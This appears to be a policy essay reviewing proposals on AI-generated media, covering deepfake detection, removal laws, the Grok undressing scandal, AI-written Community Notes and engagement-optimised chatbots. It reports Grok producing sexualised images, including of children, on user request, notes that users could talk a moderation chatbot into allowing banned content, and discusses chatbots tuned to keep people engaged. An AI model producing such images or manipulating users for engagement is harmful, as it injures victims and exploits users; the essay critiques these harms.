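The method would work equally well on a picture made in Photoshop, but it wouldn't help people who had already seen the first post, and it would spread mistaken verdicts as fast as correct ones. It also works poorly on the cheap fakes that were common in the 2024 elections. If the hoaxer had used a real photograph of an old fire with a false caption, an automatic label would also appear on honest posts of the same photograph.

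Someone also has to judge which posts are misleading. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users, as X does with Community Notes. Under that system, volunteers write and rate short corrections, and a note becomes public only if enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. The rule guards against capture by one political side, but it can leave a post uncorrected when raters don't agree. Kapoor and Narayanan observed in 2023 that only a small fraction of misleading tweets seemed to have notes, and thought the likely cause was a shortage of active contributors.

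They did admire the way a note that contributors attach to an image on X also appears on other posts with that image, even if those posts don't link to the original. This is fingerprinting within a single company, so the note won't appear with the image on Instagram unless X shares the codes.

Kapoor and Narayanan also propose that platforms require users to label synthetic content, even though companies dislike any extra step that might reduce posting. They want platforms to publish how much AI-generated content they carry, as many already do for posts they remove as hate speech. They suggest judging a fake by its harm, since a convincing fake video of a president does equal damage whether it was made with AI or with an actor in a very good mask.

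The first two of these proposals are hard to reconcile with their pessimism about detection. To enforce a labelling rule or count AI content accurately, a platform has to recognise AI content that users have not declared. Fingerprints cover only items that somebody has already identified. Without some other method, the published count would mostly measure how many users follow the rules. TikTok's figure of 3 billion has this weakness, because it counts labels and nobody outside the company knows how many AI videos went without one.

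Provenance records and watermarks added by the image generator would ease the problem. Most people who post AI images use ordinary commercial tools and aren't trying to deceive anyone, so platforms could use these marks to label and count much of what they post. Kapoor and Narayanan dismissed the marks because bad actors would avoid them. That is a sound reason not to rely on them against fraud or propaganda, but labelling and counting mainly concern images posted by people who aren't bad actors.

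Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that their approach may push costs onto fact-checkers, journalists and platforms, while the companies whose products caused the trouble pay nothing. They suspect that watermarking appeals to people partly because it at least looks like AI companies taking responsibility, but they refuse to recommend an ineffective tool on those grounds. They would make the companies pay in other ways. AI companies could fund deepfake removal services, just as Facebook funded the removal service StopNCII and provided its technical infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan call such services a stopgap and also want higher taxes on AI companies to pay for public defences.

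### Removing sexual deepfakes

Labels do little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, because the image can humiliate her even when every viewer knows it is fake. The essay's other proposals would help her more. StopNCII protects the victim's privacy by computing the image's fingerprint on her own device and sending only the fingerprint, so the image never leaves the device. Participating platforms then block uploads that match. However, she must have a copy of the image, and many victims do not know that a fake exists.

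In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes removal a legal duty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal rules on 19 May 2026. A platform must give people a way to request removal, and must take down an intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The law covers both real photographs and "digital forgeries", and the FTC says a platform that breaks it risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The agency wrote to 15 large companies before the deadline, and Newsroom America reported warning letters to a dozen websites the day after it.

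Like the essay, the law treats equally harmful fakes alike, and platforms can use fingerprints to find identical copies of a fake. The law also addresses the complaint that platforms remove images slowly. But a new fake of the same woman is not an identical copy, so she has to find it and start the removal process again.

Before the law passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, warned that it had few safeguards against false complaints and that its 48-hour deadline would push platforms to delete lawful posts without checking them. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this kind of abuse, welcomed the law's criminal penalties but feared that people would misuse the removal process. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that American courts now treat content moderation as constitutionally protected editorial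 judgment and are therefore likely to strike down rules that dictate it. Mei, who considers this a flaw in the courts' doctrine, writes mainly about state laws, but a federal duty to remove images could meet the same objection.

Other critics think removal achieves too little. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to sexual deepfakes. That broad count includes eight members, all women, whose manipulated images were still online, 22 who appeared on pages that put a link to an AI tool beside their biography or portrait, and others who appeared only in leftover search results. The researchers object that the European rules take effect after the harm, depend on victims to find and report the images, and place the strongest duties on the largest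 platforms, although most of the material is on small sites, often offshore. The same objections apply to most removal schemes. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to act against the AI tools themselves.

### Grok and the case for restricting generators

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social media platform, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask it to undress the people in ordinary photographs, and the results spread on the platform. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. Musk at first treated the craze as a joke, as Techdirt recounts, and later said that people who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several users, in some cases after reports from X.

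Regulators acted quickly at first but have made slow progress since. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. The European Commission followed on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator on 3 February. In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open with no findings, and Ofcom had narrowed it to illegal content after X fixed a separate fault in the age checks that keep children away from pornography. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok in the annual risk reports that EU law requires, but X did not mention the chatbot in any of its three reports, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

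The British case also exposed a gap in laws that focus on distribution. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could investigate how X handled the images but not how the separate Grok service created them, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers what users share with one another or find through search. The same week, it became a crime in Britain to create such an image or ask for one.

Defences against harmful fakes have come to include restrictions on the generators themselves. In January xAI announced technical limits on image generation. Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), providers must build in safeguards such as abuse detection before they offer a system in the EU. Fines can reach 35 million euros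 or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

Early evidence gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about feasibility. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the day the ban began. None of the ten sites that received an AI-generated photograph of a nonexistent person rejected it because of its content. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a law cannot recall a model that people have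 already downloaded.

Badly drafted bans may also fail in court. xAI has sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification tools, and Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who has no sympathy for the company, thinks the law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional.

The claim that restricting generation would not be useful is much weaker, and the essay's own reasoning counts against it. Kapoor and Narayanan ranked sexual deepfakes high partly because AI had made them so much easier to produce. If that made the abuse worse, making them harder to produce should reduce it. Someone determined to make such an image can still find a nudifier site, but a person acting on impulse may not bother if the app already open on his phone no longer offers the tool. Nobody has measured how many Grok users gave up and how many went elsewhere, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

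Controls on the generator also put costs on the company that makes it, as Kapoor and Narayanan wanted. The *Washington Post* reported that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which Vergnolle contrasts with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. xAI saved money on safety staff while victims, police and regulators dealt with the results. Some of the cost is now falling on the company. When SpaceX, which now owns xAI, filed to sell shares to the public, it put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than 460 million euros, according to Clubic.

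## Deciding about uses that are not malicious

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan give non-malicious uses of generative AI at least as much weight as malicious ones, because they expected companies to build the technology into social media soon and to decide which applications people got simply by releasing them. Removal laws and databases of known fakes don't address a teenager smoothing her skin with a TikTok filter, since she isn't attacking anyone.

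### Four kinds of synthetic media

Kapoor and Narayanan use the term "synthetic media" for anything people make or modify with digital technology, including ordinary photo filters. Even simple filters have led users to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, and newer AI filters such as Bold Glamour could make this worse. Kapoor and Narayanan also wonder what people will post, and how others will feel about it, once an app can make every cloudy holiday look sunny.

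Kapoor and Narayanan put "art" in quotation marks because people dispute whether AI images deserve the name. The harm in this case is to artists. Companies trained most image generators on artists' work without asking, and artists fear losing commissions for logos and branding. Adobe trained its Firefly model on licensed and public-domain images, which helps with the complaint about consent but not with the loss of work.

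The essay's main example of AI-generated illustration is a set of pictures Amnesty International used to show police brutality during Colombia's 2021 protests. Amnesty argued that the authorities could use real photographs against the protesters. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the tactic could do more harm than good at a time of worry about fake news, and Amnesty removed the pictures after criticism. They are more hopeful about AI stock photographs, and about software that changes the faces of passers-by in street photography to protect their privacy. Amnesty's case was riskier because it was documenting abuses, and anyone who wants to deny the abuses can easily use an invented picture as an excuse.

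Kapoor and Narayanan consider most AI entertainment harmless and at worst vapid, but some creators have depicted murder victims to amuse an audience. Synthetic videos already had tens of millions of views in 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan expected them to do best on platforms like TikTok, where an algorithm chooses clips for their content, largely regardless of who made them.

Kapoor and Narayanan think a ban on all AI-generated content made sense when most synthetic media was meant to mislead or abuse, but not now that people use AI for so much else. A ban would also face the same problem as classifiers, which is that there is no clear line between edited and generated content. A platform would have to decide whether the ban covers a family photograph from which someone has erased a stranger, or a 1916 photograph that a bot has colourised. The amount of AI in a picture is also a poor guide to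 its harm, since lightly retouching a face may hurt a teenager's body image more than a wholly generated cartoon does. The European ban on tools for sexual deepfakes avoids this difficulty because it depends on consent and on what the picture shows.

### Chatbots for better conversations

Kapoor and Narayanan also look for applications worth building. They use the term "pro-social chatbots" for chatbots that promote positive interactions among users. They promise four kinds in their introduction but describe five.

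| Use | What the chatbot would do | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Counterspeech | Draft corrections to misleading or hateful posts | Invented facts, reviewers who trust the software too much, and governments that use it to silence dissent |
| Conflict mediation | Suggest more respectful wording | Politeness that covers up deep divisions |
| Moderation | Explain which rule a post breaks and help to fix it | Users who talk the chatbot into allowing banned content, if it also makes the decisions |
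| Information | Find and summarise research on a disputed fact | Poor choice of sources, and invented facts |
| Writing help | Help people post in a language they don't know well | Spam and low-quality posts |

Argyle, Bail and colleagues had already tested conflict mediation in an experiment, described in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023). In October 2022, they recruited 1,574 people and paired them for online chats about American gun laws with someone who disagreed. In a random selection of the chats, the language model GPT-3 offered one partner three rewordings of a message at every other turn. One restated the other person's point, another acknowledged that the opposing view was legitimate, and the third was simply more polite. Participants could edit these or send their original message, but they accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

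The benefit went mainly to the assistant user's conversation partner. People whose partner had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect their political opponents, and about 6 points higher in chats that reached the intended four suggestions, which included only 44% of participants. Those who used the assistant did not report better conversations, but they also became more respectful of opponents. The assistant had no detectable effect on anyone's views about guns.

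Kapoor and Narayanan describe this result as a reduction in political divisiveness, which somewhat overstates it. Argyle and colleagues measured how people felt right after one chat with a stranger, and found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. An assistant inside a messaging app could repeat its suggestions every day, which might make the effect last or might teach people to ignore the assistant. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted studies on real platforms, and said that without them nobody could tell whether such tools were useful.

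### AI-written corrections on X

For counterspeech, Kapoor and Narayanan suggested that software could find possible misinformation and draft Community Notes, which volunteers would then review and vote on. X introduced almost exactly this in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system for X's owner, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% over the following year. In June 2026 the company's own AI writer, which uses versions of Grok, produced 52% of the notes that volunteers rated helpful enough to display. Of the posts that had such a note, 42% had no proposal from a human writer.

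AI made notes easy to write, but there was soon too little attention for them all, a problem that Kapoor and Narayanan say propagandists also face. A note needs about ten ratings before X can display it, and 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict had fewer. The company's AI writer therefore deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest that they will fail. Miller and colleagues emphasise that volunteers still decide what appears, but they trained the writer on what volunteers had previously found helpful, which can differ from what is true.

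Two outside researchers, Li and Bakker (2026), built an AI writer for their own trial, described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. It posted 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Among politically neutral raters, the AI notes scored about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. The advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones, which matters because the system requires agreement across political lines. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. This comparison puts the AI notes at a disadvantage because X gave the AI writer access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes came later, and later notes collect fewer ratings.

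The ratings are only partly reassuring about invented facts. Raters who found fault with a note called it incorrect about 23% of the time, whether a person or the AI had written it. They were much more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the model had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim. The AI writer also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where Li and Bakker think it needed specialised detection tools. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines another arrangement that X has been piloting, in which an AI drafts a note on a flagged post and human contributors rate the draft.

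Many people ask Grok under a post whether it is true instead of waiting for a Community Note. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that people who ask Grok about posts mostly want information or verification, so Grok already does the job that Kapoor and Narayanan imagined for an information assistant. In a sample of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about, *Fact-check?* (2026) found that 84% had no Community Note of any kind. Only 968 displayed one, and in just 55 of those cases the note had appeared before the first question to Grok.

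These counts show that Grok is quick and popular, but not how often it is right. Volunteers don't vote on its replies before they appear, so the chatbot lacks the human check that Kapoor and Narayanan included in their proposal. They worried that even human reviewers would rely too much on machines, and Li and Bakker's data show a small sign of this, since 2.6% of the human-written notes cited Grok.

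### Feeds and advertisements made for one person

Kapoor and Narayanan call three further ideas speculative. The first is a feed of posts that the platform generates itself instead of recommending other people's. Platforms know what each user has watched, and could use those records to train a model to produce whatever that person finds hardest to resist. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan saw cost as the only real obstacle.

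Two companies have since tried something similar. Meta's Vibes is a feed of AI-generated clips only, which users create from prompts, remix and share, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). OpenAI released a rival app with its video model in September 2025, according to its announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025). In both apps, users request the clips using tools the company supplies, so neither is the feed that Kapoor and Narayanan forecast.

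In February 2026 Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico after what it called strong early traction, Social Media Today reported. OpenAI, however, withdrew Sora on 26 April. Constantin (2026) gives two explanations in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. The one in the headline is the pull of endless scrolling, which OpenAI's chief executive had experienced when he researched TikTok for Sora. The one in the summary is that Sora used too much computing power. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* supports the second explanation, describing the app as one of several server-intensive side projects that the company cut. If that is right, cost was indeed the obstacle, and that obstacle may be temporary.

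The second idea is advertising that the platform writes for each viewer. In 2023 the car dealer Carvana made 1.3 million personalised videos for past customers, each with an animation of the car model the customer had bought. Kapoor and Narayanan expected platforms to go further and create the advertisements themselves from an advertiser's prompt. One reader of the newsletter summary, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, complained that the pair had counted personalised advertisements among the benefits of AI.

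The complaint is mostly unfair. The essay discusses advertisements separately from its pro-social chatbots and lists several dangers. A platform could manipulate people with private information that advertisers never see, discriminate between groups of users, or mislead people with invented claims. Kapoor and Narayanan name no benefit to the viewer. Manipulation has since become a more pressing danger, because in December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements they see. A system that also wrote the advertisements could make more intimate use of those conversations.

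The third idea would let users tell an app in plain language to show no politics for a day or no graphic videos for a week. Kapoor and Narayanan thought companies could easily build this but didn't want to offer it. Instagram moved a little in this direction in December 2025, when it began letting American users see which topics its algorithm had chosen for their video feed and ask for more or less of each.

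### Treating personalised content as high-risk

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that platforms treat any feature involving personalised AI-generated content as high-risk. A company should have to meet a high standard of transparency, consent and oversight before even experimenting with one. Their reasons include privacy and the unknown effects on users, but they stress addiction most. As evidence that engagement can be engineered, they cite a trial in which chatbots kept 30% more of their users.

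Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) ran that trial, described in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, on a Chai Research app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and a second, much smaller model picked one. That model had learned from past conversations which replies kept people talking and which made them press the button for a different answer. The company gave each version to at least 10,000 new users and counted how many were active on the thirtieth day. The best version raised that number by 30%, plus or minus 4.5 points.

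The increase is relative, so if 10 in every 100 users of the ordinary chatbot were active on day 30, 13 in every 100 would be active with the selected replies. It is also unclear whether the extra users were hooked, since many may have returned because the chatbot had become more enjoyable to talk to. Training the selecting model only to keep conversations going lengthened them by 24% but raised retention by 12%. Retention rose by 25% when the model was trained only to avoid replies that users rejected, although conversations grew by just 4%.

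Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone felt worse or struggled to stop. Their selection model learned from users in general, not from each person's history, so the trial didn't test personalised content. They also released the paper with placeholders for some of the numbers. The trial is reasonable evidence that a company can raise engagement cheaply, even with a weak model, but poor evidence of addiction.

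A better reason for the recommendation is that companies learn quickly. Chai found out in 30 days which version brought people back, and a platform can run such tests all the time. Outside researchers need far longer to discover whether a product harms its users, and by then millions of people may depend on it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which predates the essay, contains something similar. It requires the largest platforms to assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical effect on certain risks, including risks to mental health. This duty has not worked well so far, given that X never mentioned Grok in its risk reports. Two days before the essay appeared, the European Parliament voted to class the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk under the AI Act, but the final law left them out.

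### Testing early and judging the source

Kapoor and Narayanan want civil society groups to evaluate applications before companies deploy them, so the groups can warn about bad ideas and find out whether the promising ones work. They suggest that AI companies and platforms pay part of the cost. Outsiders also need access. Li and Bakker could test AI-written notes on real users because X lets anyone build a note writer and publishes the ratings, but a group that wanted to study how Vibes affects teenagers would need Meta's cooperation.

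Kapoor and Narayanan advise the public to try the tools, since using them is the best way to learn what they can and can't do. They also think prominent labels on viral fakes, such as the AI-generated pictures of the pope in a puffer jacket that many people shared in March 2023, can teach viewers how realistic these pictures have become. Specific tricks for spotting AI images go out of date quickly. People used to recognize AI portraits by their badly drawn hands, until the generators improved.

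Kapoor and Narayanan also advise people to judge a picture by its source, but admit that this is hard when trust in the media is low and politics is polarised. They warn that powerful people were already dismissing damaging material as AI-generated. In August 2024 Donald Trump did this with a photograph of a large crowd at Kamala Harris's rally in Detroit, although many journalists had been there and other pictures and videos showed the same crowd.

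Survey experiments suggest the tactic can work. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed Americans reports of real political scandals, in some cases followed by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The false denial won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but not when they had watched a video of it. The videos dated from before convincing AI video was widely available, so false denials may now work better against video than they did in the experiments.

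This makes public education harder. A campaign that teaches people only that any picture may be fake also makes false denials of real pictures more believable. The Detroit photograph was easy to defend because thousands of people had seen the crowd. A recording that one person made in a private room has no such support, so its credibility depends on who made it and whether they can show where it came from.
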